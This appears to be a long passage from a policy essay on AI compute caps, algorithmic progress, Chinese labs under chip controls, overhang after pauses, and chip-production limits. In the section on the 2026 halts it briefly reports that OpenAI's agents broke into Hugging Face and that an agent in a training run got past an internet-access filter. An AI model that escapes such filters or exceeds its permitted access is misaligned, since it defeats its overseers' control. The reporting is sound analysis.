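Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, covered a wider range of sizes. They started from the well-known estimate that efficiency grows about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

The first experiments changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The best change to normalisation improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67, and rotary position embeddings by 1.44. Other changes did less. Multiplying the separate estimates together suggested that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for mixture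 of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text, the total came to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, the smallest with 1.6 million parameters and the largest with 29 million. In each family, loss fell with training compute C according to

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the floor and α again sets how quickly the rest shrinks. They found α = 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the two curves have different slopes, the Transformer's gain is not a fixed number. It is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Within the range of the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 to 29.

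An early form of the Transformer, without four later refinements, had a scaling exponent (α) of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern Transformer's. The benefit of those refinements therefore barely depends on scale.

The other improvement that depended on scale was a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. A 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues put most extra compute into model size. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increases model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which switching to the Chinchilla rule saves almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP but gives a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023.

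Extrapolating to that size gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions would have given only about a 20-fold gain. Over eleven years, that averages 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the larger size.

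These totals are uncertain because the largest experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, and the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond that. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version for this and noted that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Better tuning of large LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort learning how to scale Transformers.

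Mixture of experts could push the share in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues assign it a fixed gain of 2, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, from 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study to 20 at only 10^20 in the other.

### Better data

Better training data is the main rival explanation, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) directly compared the effects of better data and better training recipes. Patel and Han took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

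Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. But the newest recipe with the newest data improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. As with the changes to architecture, multiplying separate improvements overstates what they achieve together.

Much of this progress would still have happened under a low cap, since it was visible at 10^19 FLOP or below. Some of it may not carry over to large models. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training data matters a lot, while large models can benefit from more text even if it is poorer. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but became less useful as compute grew, until no filtering was best.

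Epoch AI thinks data and scale both matter, but neither fully explains the measured rates of progress. It notes that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms whose gains depend on scale.

### What researchers could still find under a cap

An improvement that appears only in large models is hard to discover without training large models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would find fewer such improvements and gain less from those they already had. Forethought similarly concludes that a fixed limit on training runs would hold back AI for longer than the usual threefold estimate suggests, so governments would have less reason to ban research as well.

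An improvement that depends on scale can still show up in small experiments. The Transformer is the most important scale-dependent improvement in these studies, and its inventors needed only eight chips and 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Its advantage was already at least twentyfold at that size. Finding the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data took much more compute, about 10^23 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier got this balance wrong, partly because their models were too small.

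Researchers introduced multi-query attention in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint. Adoption was slow, but the technique later became important for running large models. A compute cap might not have prevented its discovery, but laboratories would have had less reason to use it.

The effect of a cap therefore depends on whether improvements become visible below it. The clearest evidence of scale dependence comes from experiments below 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers capped at that threshold could still detect improvements that become useful at 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP. They would miss only those that require runs above the cap, and we can't tell from these studies how many there are. They would miss far more under a research-compute cap near GPT-2's level.

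Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson agrees but replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading laboratory, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. Laboratories could still run these experiments under a training-run cap, but not under a tight hardware cap.

Post-training may be more sensitive to scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably works poorly below a certain model size, because training can reward a model only if it solves some of the problems. Nobody has measured this cleanly. Developers already use the technique successfully on today's models, so a cap at today's sizes would leave it available, but a much lower cap might not.

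### What happens to these improvements when a cap ends

Scale dependence makes a cap more effective while it lasts, but it can also make the later jump larger. Suppose researchers find an architecture under a three-year cap that improves on the Transformer's slope by as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM's. If training compute then catches up with its old trend of fivefold growth a year, it rises 125-fold, and by the formula above, the new architecture's advantage rises about 6.5-fold. Effective compute, measured against today's Transformer, would jump about 800-fold instead of 125-fold.

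The earlier comparison of growth rates assumed that a method keeps the same advantage at every size. For a method like this, efficiency measured under the cap would understate how much progress would follow once the cap was lifted. But improvements this large are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change of architecture between 2012 and 2023, and laboratories might also have found the next one without a cap.

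Once a cap ended, laboratories might also quickly make some of the discoveries it had delayed. Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements are more obvious in larger training runs, and that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today.

Other effects would reduce the jump. Under a cap, laboratories would choose the methods that work best at the permitted size, and some of these, such as strict data filtering, might no longer help in larger models. Patel and Han also think that much past work on models mainly made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. Laboratories would have little reason to do this work for sizes they could not legally train, so they would have to do much of it after the cap ended.

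## Cases from practice: chip shortages, older technologies and the pauses of 2026

Most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue came from companies that could buy as many chips as they could afford. Chinese AI laboratories have worked under a shortage since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Their experience is the nearest thing to a test of whether scarce compute makes researchers find better methods. The only cases for studying the jump that might follow a pause are older technologies that a war or a ban interrupted, and the weeks in 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training.

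### What DeepSeek invented under export controls

DeepSeek is the usual example of invention under scarcity. It introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the intermediate results that a Transformer stores about earlier text, so the model needs much less memory while it runs. It also developed a version of mixture of experts with many small parts. For its V3 model, released in December 2024, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones and wrote software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate.

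The software for exchanging data looks most like a response to the export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American rules at the time. Slow connections leave chips waiting for data, so DeepSeek had more to gain from reducing that wait than a laboratory with unrestricted chips did.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a mixed account of what drove the work. In a 2024 interview he said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. But he traced multi-head latent attention to the personal interest of a young researcher who had been studying how attention designs developed. A team then took several months to get the idea working. He also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same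 result, because their architectures, training and data were less efficient. If he was right, Chinese laboratories were then still catching up in efficiency, despite the shortage.

### How far Chinese models are behind

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work. The smaller figure draws on Epoch AI, which finds an average lag of about seven months. The larger one comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

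These figures allow a rough test of the efficiency objection. If scarcity had made Chinese researchers much more inventive, their models would be closer to the American ones than chips and distillation can explain. The difference in chips predicts a gap of 13 months, and distillation reduces that to 6.5. The actual gap is about 7 months, so chips and distillation can account for it without any extra inventiveness.

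The result depends heavily on the estimate for distillation, which rests on little evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. If distillation were worth only three months, the predicted gap would be ten months, and Chinese laboratories would have made up another three in some other way. At the growth rates used earlier, fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for efficiency, three months of progress corresponds to about twice the effective compute, so Chinese laboratories would have to be getting roughly twice as much out of each chip as American ones.

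ChinaTalk's own corrections point the other way. Its writer thinks release dates understate the American lead by about two months, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. The writer also thinks Chinese laboratories can gain in ways other than distillation: by waiting a few months to buy the same specialised training data for a fraction of the price, by adopting methods that American laboratories have already proven, or by obtaining secrets through espionage. ChinaTalk calls all of this, including distillation, "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. If the gap is larger than release dates suggest and drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, Chinese laboratories get less out of their chips than American ones do.

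The compute ratio is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a research note for Forethought, puts the United States' advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, but one leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. At the growth rates above, 16 times the compute should put a laboratory about a year ahead, close to the think tank's 13 months, while 3.5 times should put it less than six months ahead. If the 3.5 ratio is right, the actual lag would be longer than the chip shortage explains, even though copying helps to shorten it.

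Parrack expects 3.5 times the compute to make research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good models, which is close to the square root of 3.5 that Gan's model would give. A Chinese laboratory that copied nothing would therefore have to use its research compute almost twice as productively as an American one to advance at the same speed.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better software faster, and ChinaTalk agrees. American laboratories can run more experiments and probably employ more of the best researchers. Chinese inventions also reach American laboratories, which can apply them to more chips. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports that the chip shortage leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit people who now work in the United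 States. Under the efficiency objection, we would expect the opposite, although her point is about recruitment and not about how many ideas succeed.

### Why the Chinese case cannot settle the question

A steady lag of seven months means that Chinese and American models improve at about the same pace. This is weak evidence that Chinese laboratories are inventive, because a laboratory that copied everything seven months late would have the same lag. Chinese companies do copy extensively. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that they had collected its models' answers in about 16 million exchanges, and in September it attributed another 151 million exchanges to a campaign by Alibaba.

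The chip shortage is only partial, because Chinese laboratories still get smuggled chips and can rent American ones from cloud companies in other countries. They also have fewer staff and less money for salaries. By Qian's figures, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories paid about an eighth of what American ones did. So nobody can tell from their results which shortage mattered.

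Above all, nobody can observe what the same laboratories would have done with more chips. Liu and colleagues had a comparison group for the 2007 export rule, but the chip controls apply to every leading Chinese laboratory. With unlimited chips, DeepSeek might have invented less because it would have had less need to, or more because it could have tested more ideas.

Recent defences against distillation may provide better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and similar measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. If the Chinese lag grew towards 13 months over the following year, copying would account for most of China's progress beyond what its chips allow. If the lag stayed near seven months, the case for homegrown efficiency would be stronger. However, ChinaTalk warns that resellers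 offer access to American models through overseas accounts. Programming ability would also remain easy to copy, because users can still see a model's actions and test its code.

The evidence does help in judging one-sided restrictions. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the relative gap might not change much. Similarly, in Gan's model of two rival countries, the follower slows down when the leader stops. Under a worldwide cap on training runs, nobody would have a stronger model to copy, and the Chinese case includes no laboratory in that position.

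### Heninger's search for overhang in other technologies

Nobody has yet paused AI development worldwide and then resumed it, so in a 2023 post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger searched for other technologies that had shown a clear trend of improvement, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to come from outside the technology, such as from a war or a regulation. The rapid growth had to come from an important input that had kept improving during the pause, as chips would during a pause in AI.

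He went through a database with 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time, and 21 case studies of sudden technological progress. Together these gave him several hundred graphs. He also considered products that governments had banned and later fully legalised. He found no good example, and only one case in which an outside pause preceded faster growth.

That case was the land speed record. Nobody set a new one between 1939 and 1947, and substantial progress did not resume until 1963. Industry turned to more urgent work during the war, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and record speeds rose extremely fast for the next two years.

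Even so, the record did not quite return to its old trend, and another pause followed. Heninger also points out that few people invest much in breaking land speed records. If the record had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine into a car earlier, and speeds would have risen more smoothly.

Optical cables match the expected curve better. Their capacity grew steadily, stalled, and then grew rapidly until it was back on trend. But the stall had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three that worked together, so it arrived later and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and found another. Heninger excluded both cases because no outside restriction had caused the pauses.

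Alcohol seemed a promising test case because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it, but Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make. He also mentions nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power think lighter regulation could cut construction costs to a tenth of their current level, back to where they were in the 1960s, but do not expect costs to fall as far as sixty more years of the old trend would have taken them.

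A reader suggested the Washington naval treaty, which largely stopped battleship construction until it lapsed in 1936. Aircraft kept improving during that time, and by the reader's count the American carrier force grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger checked the total tonnage of several navies and found a pattern like overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He did not trust the data, which seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that navy size depends mostly on the international situation, and that the United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan with or without the treaty.

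Heninger offers several reasons why overhang might be rare, some of which concern investors, staff and the demand for inputs, as in the debate about chip production. He also doubts that bans usually end abruptly, which a sudden jump would require. American biologists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and later replaced the suspension with strict guidelines, and regulation is still tighter than it was before 1974. He also cites a study of policies that American voters decided by narrow margins in state referendums, which found that the chance of such a policy still being in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then levelled off.

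The search of several hundred graphs is less conclusive than it sounds, because most of those technologies never underwent a pause from outside and so could not have shown an overhang. Among the handful that did, Heninger found one partial example, one ban without usable cost data and one naval case with unreliable figures. These cases are too few to estimate how often catch-up happens, but they do show that resumed growth at the old rate, or slower growth, is a realistic outcome.

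A commenter on the AI Impacts post replied that AI may differ from most technologies. The commenter argued that progress is usually limited by research into the technology itself, which a pause stops, but that AI progress may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains stronger models.

The land speed record supports this reply. Aircraft makers paid to develop jet engines, so a halt in record attempts did not slow this work, and the improved engine was ready when drivers wanted it. Chip development depends more on AI, which Heninger notes is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The comparison with jet engines therefore suits a pause on large training runs better than a ban on all AI. Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible and worth worrying about, but that nobody should treat it as the likely result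 of a temporary pause.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted

OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models, which it was preparing for deployment. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) calls this an expensive decision of a kind that AI companies almost never make.

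The September halt was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the start of pre-training for its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which he explains that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its internal numbers) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values. He denies that an incident prompted the decision. He argues that six weeks is "very substantial"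 because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely, but he did not present the delay as a first step towards a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which contains the announcement and his proposals for legislation, he writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable".

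According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that Anthropic has not stopped smaller-scale research, and that this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the time lost to the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model to research stronger ones.

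| Halt | What stopped | What the halt did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | Pre-training; models already in use |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Less capable models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of its next model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research; models already on sale |

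None of the three pauses restricted chip production, and rival companies continued training, so they were much narrower than the worldwide pauses in the models of Stein-Perlman and Gan.

Outsiders also cannot verify the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The writer still believes the date moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported at the time that the delay was longer than a month. The decision therefore predates the essay by at least five weeks.

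### How much overhang a few weeks can create

A run that starts six weeks late can use the chips and methods that have arrived in the meantime. If a company's chips grow 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, it has about 11% more of them after six weeks. If efficiency grows threefold a year, its methods are about 13% more efficient. Together these give the delayed run about 26% more effective compute than it would have had in November. This is an overhang, but one far too small to be a concern.

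It does reduce the delay, however. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) reports a model in which postponing pre-training by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay would have been longer had Anthropic stopped all capability research for six weeks. Gan's catch-up formula gives a delay of about 15 days for a complete six-week halt at the start of his scenario. The two models start from different assumptions, so the comparison is rough, but both suggest that most of the lost time would be made up.

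How the companies divide their compute helps to explain Lifland's low figure. Qian cites a projection by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, that pre-training will take only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024, while post-training will take 55%. A delay in pre-training therefore leaves most of a company's compute free for other work. OpenAI's two-week halt in August, which concerned reinforcement learning, may have affected more compute than Anthropic's six-week delay. Pre-training still matters, though, because post-training builds on the model it produces.

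Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimates that if a company kept to it throughout the period in which AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The delay would recur with every generation, because each new model would start helping with the next one later.

### Whether OpenAI caught up after 28 August

Nobody can measure from public information how much OpenAI caught up after it restarted its largest run. The effect would be tiny, since a company whose stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year adds less than 4% in two weeks, and OpenAI had less than a month before it announced the next halt. By late November it had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter. Their release shows that development continued, but nobody can tell whether they were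 late, on time or early without knowing when OpenAI would otherwise have released them.

AI development was also accelerating for other reasons. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates a marked speed-up to roughly the summer of 2026. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If models began improving faster in the autumn, the cause could therefore be AI-assisted research rather than unused chips.

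Release dates can also create false jumps. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, so the public saw all at once what the company had had for months. A pause may also speed up later work without any overhang. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. If OpenAI had advanced unusually quickly after August, better security could have been the cause.

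If a company can no longer use some of its staff for scaling, critics of caps expect it to have them look for better algorithms. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it instead moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks to tighten safety*. But Anthropic chose the delay to do that work, and a company under a cap it opposed might assign its staff differently.

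Investors did not flee after the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Part of the rise came from funds that follow a widely used stock index, which had to buy the shares because the index added the company at the close of trading. The reaction to a six-week delay that smaller-scale research partly offsets is also a poor guide to how investors would react to a ban lasting years. Heninger expects fear of such a ban to drive them away.

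## Limits on data-centre size and on chip production

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training in 2026, but chip factories kept running, as they would under most proposed pauses. Some people who worry about overhang would therefore rather limit hardware. If fewer chips are made during a restriction, developers will have fewer to use in a sudden large training run when it ends.

RussellThor thinks that pausing software but not hardware gives researchers more time for alignment but makes the overhang worse, so he would prefer caps on data-centre size and on worldwide production of graphics chips. He also would not be confident that researchers had learned how to align a much stronger model even if a pause gave them fifty years with models like GPT-4. Limits on hardware would let them keep building stronger models, though with fewer chips.

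His main fear is that a better architecture will suddenly make giant sites very powerful after their builders have sold them off cheaply. He expects a gigawatt data centre to lose its value quickly in any case. If it doesn't make AI much more capable, it won't earn back its cost, and if it does, the AI will find more efficient methods and nobody will need so much power. The second argument is doubtful, because a developer with more efficient methods could run them on the whole site to get an even stronger model.

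So far the market has moved the other way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. It also reported that Anthropic, a leading laboratory, had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A slump could still come. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and took up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI saw no guarantee that it would keep growing quickly after 2026.

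If prices did collapse, a cap on data-centre size would not protect much against RussellThor's scenario, since one buyer could acquire several smaller sites. A cap on chip production would leave fewer chips for anyone to buy.

### What a production freeze does to the stock of chips

If governments froze chip production at its current level, installed AI compute would still grow, but more slowly than if production kept rising. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's installed AI compute triples every year, so two-thirds of today's stock was added in the past year. Under a freeze at that year's level, factories would add the same amount each year, and after three years the stock would be 1 + 3 × ⅔ = 3 times today's. Without the freeze, it would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times today's.

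Tripling matches Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Growth has since slowed a little. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year it measured. The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that this figure compares the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 and covers the peak 8-bit performance of all AI chips sold to date. If the stock grows g-fold a year, then after t years it is

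g^t without a freeze, and 1 + t × (1 − 1/g) with one.

With g = 2.6, a year's production is 62% of the stock. The table applies this to three years and varies the assumptions.

| What happens to production | Stock after three years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing, so the stock grows 2.6-fold a year | 17.6 |
| Stays at the past year's total | 2.8 |
| Stays at the past year's total, and owners retire chips after four years | 2.5 |
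| Stays at the rate of the latest quarter | 3.5 |
| Spending on chips stays the same, and each dollar buys 30% more compute every year | 4.2 |
| Stops completely | 1 |

If chips last four years, as assumed here, the stock levels off at four years' production, or 2.5 times today's stock, because new chips then only replace retired ones. If chips last six years, it levels off at 3.7 times today's stock.

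The row on spending shows that the effect of a freeze depends heavily on what exactly a government freezes. Epoch AI estimates that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips has historically improved by about 30% a year, so a limit on spending or on the number of chips would still let computing power grow.

A limit in FLOP per second would leave a different gap, because the capacity to run AI agents can grow faster than peak computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.6-fold over the year in which peak capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory and exchange data more quickly, which matters a lot when a model works through long tasks. Epoch AI estimates that one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200, though in a test with one model the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated speed. Reinforcement learning also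 requires a model to produce a lot of text, so better chips for running models would help with training too.

A freeze would also take effect with a delay. Manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 16 million of these were operating if buyers take one quarter to install them, and 12 million if they take two. Even if production had stopped that day, the operating stock would still have grown by 25% to 67% as buyers installed the remaining chips. Barnett also warns that states expecting a worldwide prohibition on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. An announced production cap would give them a similar reason to do so.

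### How the restrictions end

When a government lifts a training cap, developers can use chips that already exist as soon as they have a run ready. If it lifts a production cap instead, they gain only the chips that factories can make from then on.

How fast that would be depends on how much other production the factories can convert. Second Thoughts' newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that chip factories can easily switch to new designs. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and they could move capacity from other chips to AI chips. This helps explain why, by Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023.

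Suppose a three-year production freeze ends and factories repeat the surge of 2023, making six times as much computing power in the first year as they did in each year of the freeze. The stock would grow from 2.8 to 6.5 times its original level, a 2.3-fold increase, which is slightly slower than the growth before the freeze. Growth would be faster than before only if production rose sixfold again in the second year, when the stock would grow about 4.4-fold. Even then, the stock would be only a quarter of its level without the freeze. For the stock to return to trend within a year, production would have to grow roughly seventyfold.

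Some overhang could still build up in chip design, because engineers could keep improving chips during a cap on production. The first chips made afterwards would use several years of improvements. Investment in factories for other kinds of chips could also add to the overhang. But both take effect only as new chips are made, which gives governments months or years to react.

A cap on the size of data centres falls in between. The chips exist, but they sit in many smaller sites, and developers would have to build larger sites or move the chips before they could use them together. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, but building and powering a site takes much longer.

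A freeze on chip production would also make the jump at the end of a training pause smaller. In the earlier example, the pause lasts three years and efficiency grows threefold a year. If the developer's chips grow in line with the world's stock, it resumes with about 475 times the effective compute if production is unrestricted, and about 77 times if production stays at its old level. The smaller jump is still large, and three-quarters of it, measured in logarithms, comes from better methods. Those might also improve more slowly under a freeze, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But in Gan's model, the catch-up after a pause disappears only if a laboratory's compute stops growing entirely, and it would keep growing under a production freeze.

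### Why a limit on each site is weak

The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. A limit on size would stop this growth, but it would not restrict how many sites companies build.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites as an example a limit that appears in regulatory proposals, 10^20 FLOP per second for a single cluster of chips. That is the peak capacity of about 100,000 H100s, roughly the size of Colossus 1 when it opened in September 2024. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours and match the largest known training run in about two months. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate, matching that run would take about five months. 200 such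 sites could have held all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

A cap at this level would therefore still permit the largest known run. In a year at full speed, the cluster could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but if the largest runs grew fivefold each year, they would exceed that in a little over a year. Developers would then have to train across several sites, run for longer or find better methods, so the cap would encourage research on all three.

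A much lower limit would restrict data centres immediately, but governments would then have many more sites to watch. The hardware is now quite concentrated; Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A limit on size would gradually undo this concentration, which Barnett considers one of the main things that make chips easy to track. If techniques for training across separate clusters improve, he suggests that governments limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or allow only smaller ones, though he notes that smaller limits make tracking harder and more intrusive.

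A fixed limit would also become less restrictive as methods improve. To keep a site's effective compute constant while efficiency triples each year, a government would have to cut the permitted size by two-thirds every year, and few owners would build a site on those terms.

### Proposals for a worldwide production cap

A worldwide cap on chip production remains a largely informal idea. RussellThor proposes it in a sentence or two, without specifying the level of the cap, how the chips would be shared out or which institution would enforce it.

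Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works with the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training above a threshold. Some controls would be built into the hardware, such as a limit on the FLOP a chip may contribute to a run. Others would track chips and their buyers through the supply chain. The rest are export controls and production quotas, which would determine how much compute reaches the market and who may have it. The quotas would support a limit on training rather than replace it.

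Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms will soon make any fixed training threshold outdated. They suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, using broad tests of capability. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel would lower the threshold. They acknowledge that such tests are still imprecise and would require a wide safety margin.

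Barnett's regime, based on an international agreement that he and other researchers proposed in 2025, requires states to track new chips but not to limit their number. But tracking would give governments much of what they need to enforce a limit. A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and only a handful of companies supply the memory and the lithography machines. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so Barnett doesn't expect this concentration to change soon. He thinks tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already sold.

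Rapid growth in AI compute makes early tracking especially valuable. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a scheme that tracks only new chips would cover 62% of all AI compute after one year and 94% after three. If governments also held chip production at its current rate, the scheme would cover only 65% after three years, because fewer new chips would be added to the untracked old ones. But the amount of untracked compute would be the same in both cases, and Barnett argues that this amount can matter more than the share, since it may be enough for a large unmonitored run.

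To cap chip production, governments would have to decide whether to measure it in chips, FLOP per second or memory, whether to include graphics chips for games, and who gets the limited supply. The country with the most chips when the cap began would keep its lead for years, so other countries would have little reason to agree unless the cap favoured them.

### The American moratorium bill

The best-known American proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 25 March 2026 as S. 4214. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him, and the House version is H.R. 9442.

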